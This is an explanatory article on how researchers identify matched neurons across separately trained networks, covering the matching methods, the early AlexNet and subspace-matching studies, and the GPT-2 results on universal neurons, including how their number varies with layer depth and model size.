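# How neurons that match across neural networks vary with model size, performance and layer depth

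## What it means for a neuron to match across networks

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of many units called neurons. Each neuron uses weights learned in training to turn the numbers it receives from the layer below into a new number. Training starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same task end up with different weights, and the seventeenth neuron in a layer of one has no particular relation to the seventeenth in the other. Yet some neurons in one network respond to the same inputs as a neuron in the other. Both might become active just after a comma, for example, or on curved edges at a particular angle. These are called matched neurons. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) looked for them in image networks, and *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) counted them in language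 models of up to 30 billion parameters. The comparison requires every activation of both networks, so the evidence comes from open models, not current frontier systems.

Researchers are interested in matched neurons because of the universality hypothesis, the idea that separately trained networks learn the same features, where a feature is a property of the input that a network detects. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on reading image networks neuron by neuron, proposes that analogous features, and analogous circuits of connected features, form across models and tasks. If this were true in the strongest sense, Olah and colleagues wrote, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and consult it for each new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that those stopped changing.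 Their own evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that they had seen a couple of low-level features, such as curve detectors, recur in several image architectures.

Researchers hope that an interpretation worked out in one model will carry over to others. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) states that, if the universality hypothesis holds, what researchers learn from small models will transfer to the state-of-the-art models that people use. The paper distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, from a weak form, in which common principles exist but each model implements them somewhat arbitrarily. Its experiments on small networks trained to compose elements of mathematical groups favoured the weak form, as did the literature reviewed in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024).

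Matching single neurons tests for a demanding kind of similarity between networks. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, point out that two networks can agree in their outputs, in the algorithm they run, in the information their layers contain, or in the individual components that carry out the computation. Neuron matching concerns the components, so networks with few matching neurons may still agree in the other ways. Gurnee and colleagues also used matches to choose which neurons to study first, because neurons that recur across networks are probably more fundamental.

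### Neurons and activations

A convolutional network, the classic design for images, slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, one for each position, that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. The filter and its grid together are called a channel. Studies of matching treat each channel as one neuron because the same weights produce every number in its grid. The first layer of the networks that Li and colleagues trained has 96 channels, each with a 55-by-55 grid, so a single image gives each neuron 3,025 activations.

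In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the neurons sit in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. The model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector of numbers for each token position. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP layers, which alternate with them, work on each position separately. Given the vector $h$ at one position, an MLP layer first computes

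$$m = \phi(W_{\text{in}}\,h + b_{\text{in}})$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$ is a learned matrix, $b_{\text{in}}$ a learned vector, and $\phi$ a simple nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate by itself. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, $\phi$ lets large positive values through almost unchanged and squashes strongly negative ones to nearly zero. Each coordinate of $m$ is a neuron, and its value at a given token is its activation there. A second matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, then turns $m$ into the layer's output. Transformers for images work the same way, with small patches of the picture in place of tokens.

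This definition excludes attention heads and directions in activation space that combine many neurons. Dravid and colleagues therefore warn against treating their matched neurons as a complete account of what two models share.

### Comparing responses to the same inputs

Researchers compare two networks by running both on the same images or texts and recording every neuron's activation at every position. Dravid and colleagues used about 10 million tokens for each comparison, and Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million.

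The recorded positions have to line up, which takes some care when the models differ in design. Suppose one language model splits "internationally" into "inter", "national" and "ly", and another splits it into "inter", "nation" and "ally". The only boundary they share is after "inter", so Dravid and colleagues would compare the two models on the spans "inter" and "nationally", averaging the activations of all tokens that overlap each span. For image models, they resample the coarser grid to the resolution of the finer one.

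Each neuron now has a long list of activations, with one entry for each of $N$ aligned positions. The similarity of neuron $a$ in one network to neuron $b$ in the other is the Pearson correlation of their lists:

$$r(a,b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{a_t-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}\cdot\frac{b_t-\mu_b}{\sigma_b}$$

Here $\mu$ is a neuron's mean activation over the sample and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the two neurons rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if there is no linear relation between them, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Li and colleagues chose this measure because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes differences of scale, so a neuron whose activations run from 0 to 2 can correlate perfectly with one whose activations run from 0 to 50. They repeated their matching with mutual information, which also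 captures nonlinear relations, and in the first layer seven of the eight best-matched pairs stayed the same.

Two neurons can be highly correlated without detecting the same feature. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture and one for whole dog bodies, which would often be active together on ordinary photographs. Correlation measures agreement only on the sampled inputs, so the same pair could be less correlated on another sample.

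### Three matching rules

The correlations form a table with nearly ten billion entries for two networks the size of GPT-2 medium, which have 98,304 neurons each. Researchers use three matching rules to turn this table into a list of neuron pairs.

The simplest method pairs each neuron in network A with the most correlated neuron anywhere in network B, and counts the pair as a match if the correlation exceeds a threshold. Gurnee and colleagues use this method, but they first subtract a baseline from the correlation and call the result excess correlation. They set the threshold at 0.5 and concede that no principled threshold exists.

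Mutual nearest neighbours is a stricter condition, under which neuron $a$ in network A and neuron $b$ in network B match only if each is the other's most correlated neuron in the opposite network. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) applied a looser version to image models, requiring only that each neuron be among the other's five nearest. Dravid and colleagues require the single nearest and call the resulting pairs Rosetta Neurons.

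One-to-one assignment gives each neuron exactly one partner, choosing the pairing of all neurons that has the highest total correlation. Li and colleagues did this layer by layer between networks of identical shape. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) generalises the method to layers of unequal size by letting a neuron divide its weight among several partners.

A small invented example shows how far the rules can diverge. Network A has neurons A1, A2 and A3, network B has B1, B2 and B3, and their correlations are:

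| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With a threshold of 0.5 on the best partner, there are three matches, because the best correlations of A1, A2 and A3 are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. A1 and A2 both match B1, which this rule permits. Mutual nearest neighbours gives two matches, A1 with B1 and A3 with B3. A2 has no match because its best partner, B1, correlates better with A1. Assignment gives three pairs, A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, with a total correlation of 1.9. The next best pairing, which swaps the partners of A1 and A2, totals 1.7. A2 and B2 have a correlation of only 0.4, but assignment pairs them because it requires each to have a partner.

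The disagreement is only about A2. Because A1 correlates with B1 at 0.9 and A2 does at 0.8, A1 and A2 must correlate with each other at 0.46 or more, so they probably do overlapping jobs. Network A uses two neurons where network B uses one. Li and colleagues suspected something similar in their image networks. If one network covers human faces with six filters and another with five, a one-to-one assignment pairs the sixth filter with an almost unrelated one. A2 therefore has a match if the question is whether its response recurs in network B, but not if the question is whether a separate neuron there corresponds to it.

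The best-partner rule has two properties that matter for comparisons across model sizes. First, its result depends on which network it starts from. In the example, starting from network B gives two matches instead of three, because the best correlation of B2 is 0.4. Second, it favours wide layers, which contain more candidate partners for each neuron. Khosla and Williams illustrate this with two three-neuron networks that have nothing in common and a six-neuron network that contains a perfect partner for every neuron in both. Averaging the best correlations gives the two small networks a similarity of 0 to each other and of 1 to the large one.

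The mutual rule treats both networks alike but has no minimum correlation, so dividing every number in the table by ten would leave the same two matches. It also returns at least one match for any two networks, because the largest entry in the table is the largest in both its row and its column. A count of matches under this rule therefore means little without knowing how many would appear by chance. Under assignment, the size of the layer fixes the number of pairs in advance, so only the pairs' correlations carry information.

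### Match count and match share

The match count is the number of matched neurons, and the match share is that number divided by all the neurons in the network. The count can rise while the share falls. If a network of 10,000 neurons has 1,000 matches and one of 100,000 neurons has 5,000, the larger network has five times as many matches, but its share is 5% instead of 10%. Dravid and colleagues report this pattern in real models, with larger networks having more matched neurons but a smaller match share.

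Whether to use the count or the share of matching neurons depends on the purpose. The count is useful for building a catalogue of reusable neurons, and the share shows how much of a model that catalogue would cover. When the two networks differ in size, the same list of pairs gives a different share for each network. Dravid and colleagues limit this problem by pairing models of roughly equal size and dividing by the average of their neuron counts.

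### The same information in different neurons

Two layers can carry exactly the same information although their neurons do not line up. Take a layer with two neurons, $x$ and $y$, that vary independently and equally strongly. Say $x$ responds to wheels and $y$ to fur. A second network has the same two features but with the axes turned by 45 degrees, so that its neurons are

$$u = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{y-x}{\sqrt{2}}$$

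The two layers carry the same information, since the next layer's weights can recover $x = (u-v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $y = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$. The distance between any two inputs is also the same in both layers. But the second network has no wheel neuron or fur neuron. Every correlation between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other is 0.71 or −0.71, so a researcher who requires a correlation of at least 0.8 finds no matches.

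This pair of layers would still pass a threshold of 0.5, but the correlation falls as a neuron mixes more features. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows that a neuron that mixes $n$ independent features equally has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{n}$ with a neuron dedicated to one of them, which is 0.58 for three features and 0.1 for a hundred. In a wide layer, a rotation can therefore push every correlation below any sensible threshold while preserving the information.

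For this reason representational similarity, a score for how alike two whole layers are, is a different quantity from a match count. Khosla and Williams make the relation exact. Put the activations of the two layers in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and centre and scale them. One standard measure, the Procrustes distance, is

$$\min_{Q}\ \lVert X - YQ \rVert$$

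where $Q$ may be any rotation or reflection. The one-to-one matching distance has the same formula, except that $Q$ may only reorder the neurons. Reorderings are a special case of rotations and reflections, so layers that match perfectly neuron by neuron have a Procrustes distance of zero, while a distance of zero guarantees no matching neurons. Other popular scores, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), ignore rotations as well. That is deliberate: *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that a strict unit-to-unit requirement would exaggerate the difference between networks with the same geometry.

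A low match count is weak evidence that two networks have learned different features. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks, from different random starts, to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. With more features than neurons, the features had to share neurons, which is called superposition. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all 64 features, yet almost no neuron in one had a counterpart in the other whose mixture of shared features correlated with its own at 0.5 or above. When they unpacked the activations with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that separate mixed features into a larger set of mostly inactive units, one-to-one agreement rose sharply for the pairs with 16 and 32 neurons. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) likewise describes a high degree of similarity across language models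 in the features that sparse autoencoders extract.

There would be little point in counting matched neurons if a layer's axes were entirely arbitrary. There is some reason to think they are not, because the function $\phi$ acts on each neuron separately, so a rotated layer is not interchangeable with the original in the way a reordered one is. Khosla and Williams found that the responses of individual units agree across networks more than expected by chance, even in deep layers. Li and colleagues had examined the extent of this agreement in four image networks in 2015.

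## Image networks trained from different random seeds, 2015 to 2018

Li and colleagues trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet, each from a different random start. AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected ones. The original split some layers into halves with no connections between them, so that the model would fit on two graphics processors. Li and colleagues removed the split to study only the groupings of neurons that arise in training. They trained the networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and all four reached similar accuracy on the validation images (58.65% to 58.84%).

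The correlations were computed on the validation images, always within the same layer. The figures below are for the first two networks, Net1 and Net2.

### Single neurons, layer by layer

Li and colleagues paired the neurons by semi-matching, which gives each neuron its best partner, and by matching, which assigns partners one-to-one. Both methods chose the same partner for most conv1 neurons, especially the best-correlated ones. Where they differed, the partner assigned by matching was often much less correlated.

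The semi-matched correlations in conv1 ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Li and colleagues compared the paired neurons by looking at the image patches that activated each one most strongly. The best eight pairs were nearly identical, while the worst eight showed features that no single neuron in the other network had learned. They found the same mixture in all five convolutional layers and concluded that networks reliably learn a core set of features, along with rarer ones that only some networks learn.

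Agreement was highest in conv1 and lowest in conv4 under both methods. The table shows the share of Net1 neurons in each layer that had no one-to-one match above a correlation of 0.5. The last column gives the number of neurons that did have such a match, calculated by multiplying the remaining share by the size of the layer.

| Layer | Neurons | Share with no match above 0.5 | Approximate number with a match |
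|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 80 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 161 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 142 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 31 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 64 |

The conv2 layer has twice as many matched neurons as conv1, but a smaller share of its neurons have a match. Across all five layers, about 35% of neurons have a match.

The shares fall steeply from conv1 to conv4 and partly recover in conv5, which does better than conv4 but worse than conv2 and conv3. This only partly supports Li and colleagues' description of conv1 and conv5 as the layers that match best on average, with a harder region in between.

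Layer width cannot explain the fall. Best correlations tend to be higher in wider layers, yet the narrowest layer matches best, and conv4 does far worse than conv3, which is equally wide. The sizes of the correlations are harder to interpret than the trend because Li and colleagues did not run a null test, such as a comparison with untrained networks. Some of the weaker correlations may therefore come from properties that all photographs share rather than from features that both networks learned.

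### Features that match only as small groups

A neuron with no good match might still detect something that the other network represents with several neurons. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other. They added a penalty on weight size that pushes most of the weights to zero. If the prediction stays accurate under a strong penalty, a few neurons are enough to predict the target neuron.

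In conv1, the prediction error was 0.170 with no penalty and 0.172 with a penalty of $10^{-3}$. The same penalty raised the conv2 error only from 0.372 to 0.392. The sparse versions that Li and colleagues chose used an average of 4.7 neurons to predict each conv1 neuron and 2.5 to predict each conv2 neuron.

The method failed in the deeper layers. With no penalty, the errors were 0.434 in conv3, 0.478 in conv4 and 0.484 in conv5. The heaviest penalty gave errors of about 0.5 in every layer. A mapping with no useful weights would presumably do the same, so the conv4 and conv5 predictions were only slightly better than that. Li and colleagues did not know whether the representations differed or the fitting procedure had found poor weights. The fitting may be at fault, because a light penalty lowered the error in all five layers.

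Li and colleagues also clustered the neurons of both networks together by correlation, as they had in the workshop version of the paper. The clusters often contained unequal numbers of neurons from the two networks. For example, one conv2 cluster of neurons that responded to green objects had four from Net1 and three from Net2.

Li and colleagues related these results to an old debate about whether networks use a local code, with one neuron per feature, or a distributed code, with each feature spread over many neurons. A local code would have been suggested if every neuron had matched one-to-one, and a fully distributed code if predicting a neuron had required the other network's whole layer. They concluded that the first two layers mix a local code with a "slightly distributed" one, in which small groups of neurons span the same subspace in both networks but the individual neurons represent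 different directions within it.

### Subspace matches

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, set out to study such groups more rigorously. John Hopcroft co-wrote both papers, but the second one's conclusions were much more negative.

Their starting point is that the next layer only receives weighted sums of a layer's neurons. If two groups of neurons can produce the same weighted sums, they offer the next layer the same information. Wang and colleagues write a neuron's activations over all sampled inputs as a vector $z$. The span of a group is the set of all weighted sums of its members' vectors. A group $X$ in one network and a group $Y$ in the other form a match with tolerance $\epsilon$ if

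$$\operatorname{dist}(z_x, \operatorname{span}(Y)) \le \epsilon\,\lVert z_x\rVert \ \text{ for every } x \in X,$$

and the same holds with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged. In words, each group must be able to reproduce every neuron in the other, with an error of at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of that neuron's length. At $\epsilon = 0$ the two spans must be identical.

The union of two matches is also a match, so every pair of layers has a single largest match, called the maximum match. The algorithm for finding it starts with all the neurons in both layers and deletes any neuron that the remaining neurons in the other layer cannot reproduce within the tolerance $\epsilon$. Each deletion leaves fewer neurons to reproduce the others with, so the algorithm repeats the check until no more neurons need deleting. The remaining neurons are the maximum match. Their share of all the neurons in the two layers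 is the maximum matching similarity, which runs from 0 to 1. Raising $\epsilon$ never lowers this similarity.

Wang and colleagues also define a simple match as one that cannot be formed by combining smaller matches, because a maximum match can be large even if no individual neurons correspond. Many simple matches with one neuron on each side would mean that many individual neurons correspond across the networks. If all the simple matches are large, the correspondence is only between large groups of neurons.

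The rotated layers from the wheel and fur example show how the tolerance affects matching. Each layer's pair of neurons can be recovered exactly from the other's, so the two pairs match even at $\epsilon = 0$. But the closest multiple of $u$ misses $x$ by 0.71 of the length of $x$. Below a tolerance of 0.71, the four neurons therefore form one simple match, which cannot be split into smaller matches. Above it, $x$ matches $u$ on its own, and the same two layers appear to agree neuron by neuron.

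Wang and colleagues applied this to VGG and ResNet networks, two families of image classifiers that are deeper than AlexNet. They trained most of the networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, where accuracies ranged from 91% to 95%, and trained one VGG design on ImageNet. For each design, they trained five networks from different random starts and compared them in pairs, always at the same layer.

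In most convolutional layers the maximum matching similarity was very low, and in the deeper networks it was almost zero. It was higher near the input and, on CIFAR-10, near the output, but Wang and colleagues did not take either rise as evidence of shared features. Near the input, both networks process the same data with filters that have few parameters, so their activations lie in low-dimensional spaces, where high similarity is easier to reach. Near the output, two accurate networks give nearly the same answers, which requires their last layers to be similar. Similarity did not rise near the output of the ImageNet networks, which Wang and colleagues attributed to those networks' lower accuracy.

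The simple matches support Wang and colleagues' interpretation of the layers near the output. In one such layer, at a tolerance of 0.152, the maximum match contained 118 neurons from one network. The simple matches they plotted for it had sizes of roughly 85 to 110, so the maximum match could hardly be divided into smaller matches. In a layer near the input, at a looser tolerance of 0.300, the maximum match contained 44 neurons and few of the simple matches were small. They concluded that almost no single neurons or small sets of neurons learn similar representations, even in layers near the input or output. They did find a few small simple matches in fully connected layers, and displayed the images that activated those neurons most.

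A reviewer asked for a null test in the NIPS reviews of *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018). The paper's supplement includes comparisons with untrained networks, and two untrained networks were somewhat similar by this score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to both networks having drawn their weights from the same distribution. A low but non-zero score between trained networks is therefore not evidence that they learned anything in common.

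### Why the verdicts differ

Most of the disagreement comes from how similar neurons must be to count as a match. For two single neurons, Wang and colleagues' tolerance of $\epsilon$ means that the cosine of the angle between their activation vectors must be at least $\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$ in absolute value. If the activations have mean zero, the cosine is the correlation. A tolerance of 0.3 then requires a correlation of 0.95, and a tolerance of 0.152 requires 0.99. The threshold of 0.5 that Li and colleagues used corresponds to a tolerance of 0.87. The conversion is only approximate, because Wang and colleagues did not subtract the means, but the gap between the two papers' thresholds is large.

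The same conversion works for groups of neurons. If a mapping with no information has an error of 0.5, the sparse conv1 mapping's error of 0.235 means that it left about 47% of the variance unexplained, which corresponds to a tolerance of nearly 0.7. Even the mapping that could use all 96 neurons left about a third unexplained, for a tolerance of about 0.58. By the standard of Wang and colleagues, no group of neurons matches the average conv1 neuron in the 2015 networks at a tolerance of 0.3. Li and colleagues described this kind of partial resemblance as a shared subspace.

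Partial overlap also causes a more basic problem for subspace matching. Suppose the signals $s$, $p$ and $q$ are independent, with mean zero and equal variance. One network has the neurons $s+p$ and $s-p$, and the other has $s+q$ and $s-q$. Both networks can recover $s$ exactly by adding their two neurons. But neither can reproduce any neuron in the other with an error below 0.71 of that neuron's length, so the maximum match is empty for any smaller tolerance. Each neuron has a correlation of 0.5 with each neuron in the other network, which equals the threshold Li and colleagues used. The NIPS reviewer had asked about the general case, in which two layers share a particular combination of all their neurons but no subset of neurons spans the same space. The reviewer also asked how to interpret the size of $\epsilon$, since the lower layers became highly similar only at 0.5.

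The example also shows that two networks can have identical outputs and no match in a hidden layer, if the next layer uses only $s$. Johnson (2019) made this argument in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, a reply to Wang and colleagues. The general point is right, but his example fails because, with the weights he printed, the two networks have different outputs for the first input and their hidden layers do contain a match. He also argues that unmatched layers may still be isomorphic as vector spaces. That is a weak form of similarity, because any two spaces with the same number of dimensions are isomorphic, whatever features they represent.

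Wang and colleagues' stricter criterion does not fully explain why they found almost no single-neuron matches near the input. The best conv1 pairs in the 2015 networks had correlations close to 1, so they should count as matches even at a tight tolerance. The two papers used networks with different designs and, in most cases, different training data, and neither paper applied both criteria to the same pair of networks. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the remaining difference in results comes from the networks themselves.

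Wang and colleagues left open whether their networks had learned different representations or whether subspace matching was a poor measure of similarity. Later evidence suggests that the measure was at least partly at fault. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that networks trained from different random starts have similar large principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, so the distances between images are similar too. Exact subspace matching ignores how much activations vary along each direction, so a mismatch in a minor direction can break a match as easily as one in a major direction. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA, a whole-layer score that takes this variation into account, to identify which layer in one network corresponded to which in another. Because CKA ignores rotations, a high score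 doesn't show that individual neurons match.

### What the early studies showed about depth and size

Both papers found more agreement near the input than in the middle of the network. This is the most secure result of the period because the papers used different criteria and designs, but for single neurons it rests mainly on one pair of AlexNet-type networks. Both papers also found that agreement rose again somewhat in later layers. Li and colleagues found this in conv5, AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but reported no matching results for the three layers after it. Wang and colleagues examined layers near the output and found agreement between large sets of neurons, not individual ones. Neither result settles whether late layers are more task-specific.

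The two papers contain almost no evidence about model size. Li and colleagues used a single design and left networks with different numbers of layers or different layer sizes to future work. Wang and colleagues tested designs of different depths and remarked that similarity was almost zero in deep networks, which is the closest either paper comes to a finding about size. But they compared only networks of the same design with each other, and the designs that differed in depth also differed in other ways. They could have compared networks of different widths, because their measure, *maximum matching similarity*, can compare layers of different widths, according to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures.

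Studies from this period also did not isolate the effect of performance on neuron matching. The four networks of Li and colleagues differed in accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The low-accuracy ImageNet networks of Wang and colleagues differed from most of the others in training data as well as accuracy, so differences in matching could not be attributed to accuracy alone.

Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks learn more similar representations. Similarity stopped rising at fewer channels in early layers than in later ones. They measured similarity with CKA rather than by counting matched neurons.

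## Five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds

Gurnee and colleagues counted matched neurons in language models of two sizes and found more in the smaller one. At each size, they compared five models with the same design and training data but different random seeds, which set the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They assumed that changing the seed is the smallest change anyone can make to a model. Models that differ in more than the seed should share fewer neurons, so the share of neurons that match across seeds is a rough upper bound for such models.

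The models came from Stanford CRFM (2021), a research centre that trained five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium so that others could study the effects of randomness. Each copy trained for 400,000 steps on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Runs often crashed until the team raised the numerical precision of one step in the attention layers. The team warned that many of the finished runs might still have "structural flaws". Stanford CRFM puts the two sizes at 124 and 355 million parameters, while Gurnee and colleagues give 160 and 410 million. Each difference is about the size of the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. GPT-2 uses this matrix again to turn vectors back into token scores, so the higher figures probably count it twice.

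Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M, which comes from another open model family and has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small. They used 100 million input tokens from the test set of the Pile, a large mixed collection of texts, leaving out padding, line breaks and the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that marks the start of each text. For each kind of model, they took one, model a, as the reference and correlated each of its neurons with every neuron in the other four models, in any layer.

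Computing the Pearson correlations did not require storing the activations. As the text passes through the models, a program can keep running sums of each neuron's activations, their squares, and the products of the activations for each pair of neurons, then calculate the correlations from these sums at the end.

### Excess correlation and the rotated baseline

Li and colleagues had no baseline for their correlations. Gurnee and colleagues built one into the score itself. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ in model a is

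$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m\in\{b,c,d,e\}}\Bigl(\max_{j\in N(m)} r(i,j)\;-\max_{k\in N_R(m)} r(i,k)\Bigr)$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation and $N(m)$ is the set of neurons in model $m$. The set $N_R(m)$ contains the units that result from randomly rotating each layer of model $m$. The first term is the neuron's best correlation with a real neuron, and the second is its best correlation with a rotated one. The score averages the difference over the four other models.

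To rotate a layer, they put its activations in a matrix $V$, with one row for each neuron, and multiply it by a square matrix $R$ of random Gaussian numbers. Each row of $RV$ is then a random weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer. (A Gaussian matrix is only approximately a rotation, but it is close enough for this purpose.)

The rotated layer has the same information and number of candidate partners as the original, and differs only in its axes. If the original axes were also arbitrary, the two maxima would be about equal and the excess correlation would be near zero. A clearly positive score therefore means that individual neurons agree, not just that the two layers contain the same information. The baseline also partly offsets the advantage of wide layers under the best-partner rule, because a wider layer has more rotated candidates too.

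The size of the baseline varies by neuron. If the 4,096 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 medium were independent and equally variable, a random mixture of them would typically have a correlation of about 1/64 with any one of them, and subtracting the baseline would make little difference. If the whole layer shared one signal, random mixtures would contain it too, and a neuron that followed it would have a high baseline. A neuron with a baseline of 0.2 needs an average best correlation above 0.7 to count as universal, and one with a baseline of 0.5 or more can never qualify because it would need a correlation above 1.

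This makes the threshold stricter than it looks. Li and colleagues matched 35% of neurons in their image networks, but they counted any raw correlation above 0.5 as a match, so their figure is not comparable with the much lower shares in GPT-2.

An average over four models could hide a neuron that matches well in some and badly in others. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues took each neuron's best correlation in each of the four models and subtracted the lowest from the highest. The difference averaged 0.049 across all neurons and 0.105 across universal ones, so a neuron with a close match in one model usually has one in the others.

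### Fewer matches in the larger model

The table gives the share of neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5. The counts for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M are the reported shares multiplied by the number of neurons.

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Neurons per layer | 3,072 | 4,096 | 3,072 |
| Neurons in total | 36,864 | 98,304 | 36,864 |
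| Training data | OpenWebText | OpenWebText | The Pile |
| Match share | 4.16% | 1.23% | 1.26% |
| Match count | about 1,530 | 1,253 | about 460 |

Gurnee and colleagues report 1,253 neurons, or 1.23%, for GPT-2 medium, but 1,253 of 98,304 is 1.27%. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.

GPT-2 medium has 2.7 times as many neurons as GPT-2 small, but about 18% fewer matched neurons. In contrast, Dravid and colleagues, using mutual nearest neighbours, found more matched neurons in larger models.

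Gurnee and colleagues called the gap surprising. One explanation they offered was that larger models have fewer universal neurons. As possible support, they cited Bills and colleagues (2023), who observed that fewer neurons in larger models had good plain-language explanations. They left the question open until someone could test larger models trained from several seeds.

The paper's Pythia result is a reason to doubt that size is the cause. Pythia-160M has exactly as many neurons as GPT-2 small, but its share of matching neurons is less than a third as high. That share is nearly the same as in GPT-2 medium, and the distributions of correlations in those two models are almost identical, so GPT-2 small is the outlier. Pythia-160M differs from GPT-2 small in training data, position encoding and numerical precision, and it was trained without dropout (the random silencing of units). Any of these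 differences might matter as much as size, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Another possible cause is redundancy. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many universal neurons seemed to be duplicates of others in the same model, including 105 that responded to the BOS token. Under the best-partner rule, each near duplicate adds one to the count. GPT-2 small also had more neurons with similar weights than the other two models. Its 1,530 matches may therefore represent fewer than 1,530 distinct features, though nobody has recounted them with duplicates merged.

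Gurnee and colleagues considered several reasons why a model would have near-duplicate neurons. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, might encourage a model to spread a computation over several neurons. Some duplicates might be left over from earlier in training. Others might respond alike to common features but differ in the rarer ones they detect, or they might form an ensemble whose errors partly cancel. Very few pairs had identical weights, which Gurnee and colleagues took as support for the last two explanations.

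The comparison between sizes also uses only one reference model per size. The paper doesn't report the share of matching neurons when model b, c, d or e is the reference, so it is unclear how much the 4.16% would vary between seeds. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on the small models, used the same threshold and again took model a as the reference. A better test of size is now possible with PolyPythias (van der Wal et al., 2025), which has 45 new training runs, with nine seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters.

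The absolute size of the shares also depends on the threshold. An early version of the paper by Gurnee and colleagues cited the low shares as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of what a network does. The published version omits this claim. It reports only that about 1–5% of neurons pass a certain threshold, and adds a plot of how this percentage changes with the threshold.

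### How universal neurons differ from the rest

Gurnee and colleagues expected universal neurons to be monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one coherent feature. They cited earlier work on toy models, which had found that the features with the greatest effect on a network's error get dedicated neurons. They reasoned that these features should be the same in networks trained on the same data, so the neurons dedicated to them should match.

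The other reason is that a particular combination of features is unlikely to recur by chance. Suppose there are 100,000 features and each neuron combines two of them at random. There are then about five billion possible pairs, and the chance that a particular pair recurs somewhere in a network of 98,304 neurons is about 1 in 50,000. If each neuron held only one feature, the chance of a match would be far higher. These numbers are invented, but the chance falls steeply with each feature added to a neuron.

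To test the expectation, they compared universal neurons with other neurons in the same layer. Several of the measures concern the pre-activation, the number that a neuron computes before the nonlinear function $\phi$ acts on it. Universal neurons stood out in these ways:

- Their weights are large. Weight decay makes large weights costly, so Gurnee and colleagues inferred that these neurons are important to the model.
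- Their input bias, the constant that the neuron adds to its weighted inputs, is strongly negative. It keeps the pre-activation below zero on most tokens, so the neurons are active less often.
- Their pre-activations have high skew and kurtosis. Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis how much of its variation comes from extreme values.

Other neurons usually have a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, like a Gaussian distribution. A neuron that was 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest would have a skew of about 10 and a kurtosis of about 98. Universal neurons are closer to this pattern because they are usually negative and occasionally very positive, as a detector for one rare feature would be.

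High skew and kurtosis are only indirect evidence of monosemanticity, because a neuron that responded to three unrelated rare words would also have them. The evidence is stronger for the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues interpreted individually.

Gurnee and colleagues found a contrasting group among the neurons that are active on a very large share of tokens. Almost all of these have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so when active they output roughly the opposite of the direction they detect. Most are in the first quarter of the network, and they have little excess correlation. Gurnee and colleagues listed this among the results they did not fully understand.

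### Depth specialization and the neuron families

A neuron's most correlated neuron in another model tends to be in the same layer or at a similar depth. Gurnee and colleagues call this depth specialization. For each layer of model a, they calculated the fraction of its neurons whose most correlated neuron was in each layer of the other models. They searched every layer, so the method did not force neurons to match by depth. They also included all neurons, not just universal ones, so even neurons without a close match tend to resemble neurons at a similar depth more than neurons elsewhere.

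Gurnee and colleagues suggest that studies of larger models could use this finding to save computation by comparing only adjacent layers. In GPT-2 medium, comparing each layer only with its counterpart in the other model and that counterpart's immediate neighbours would reduce the 576 pairs of layers to 70.

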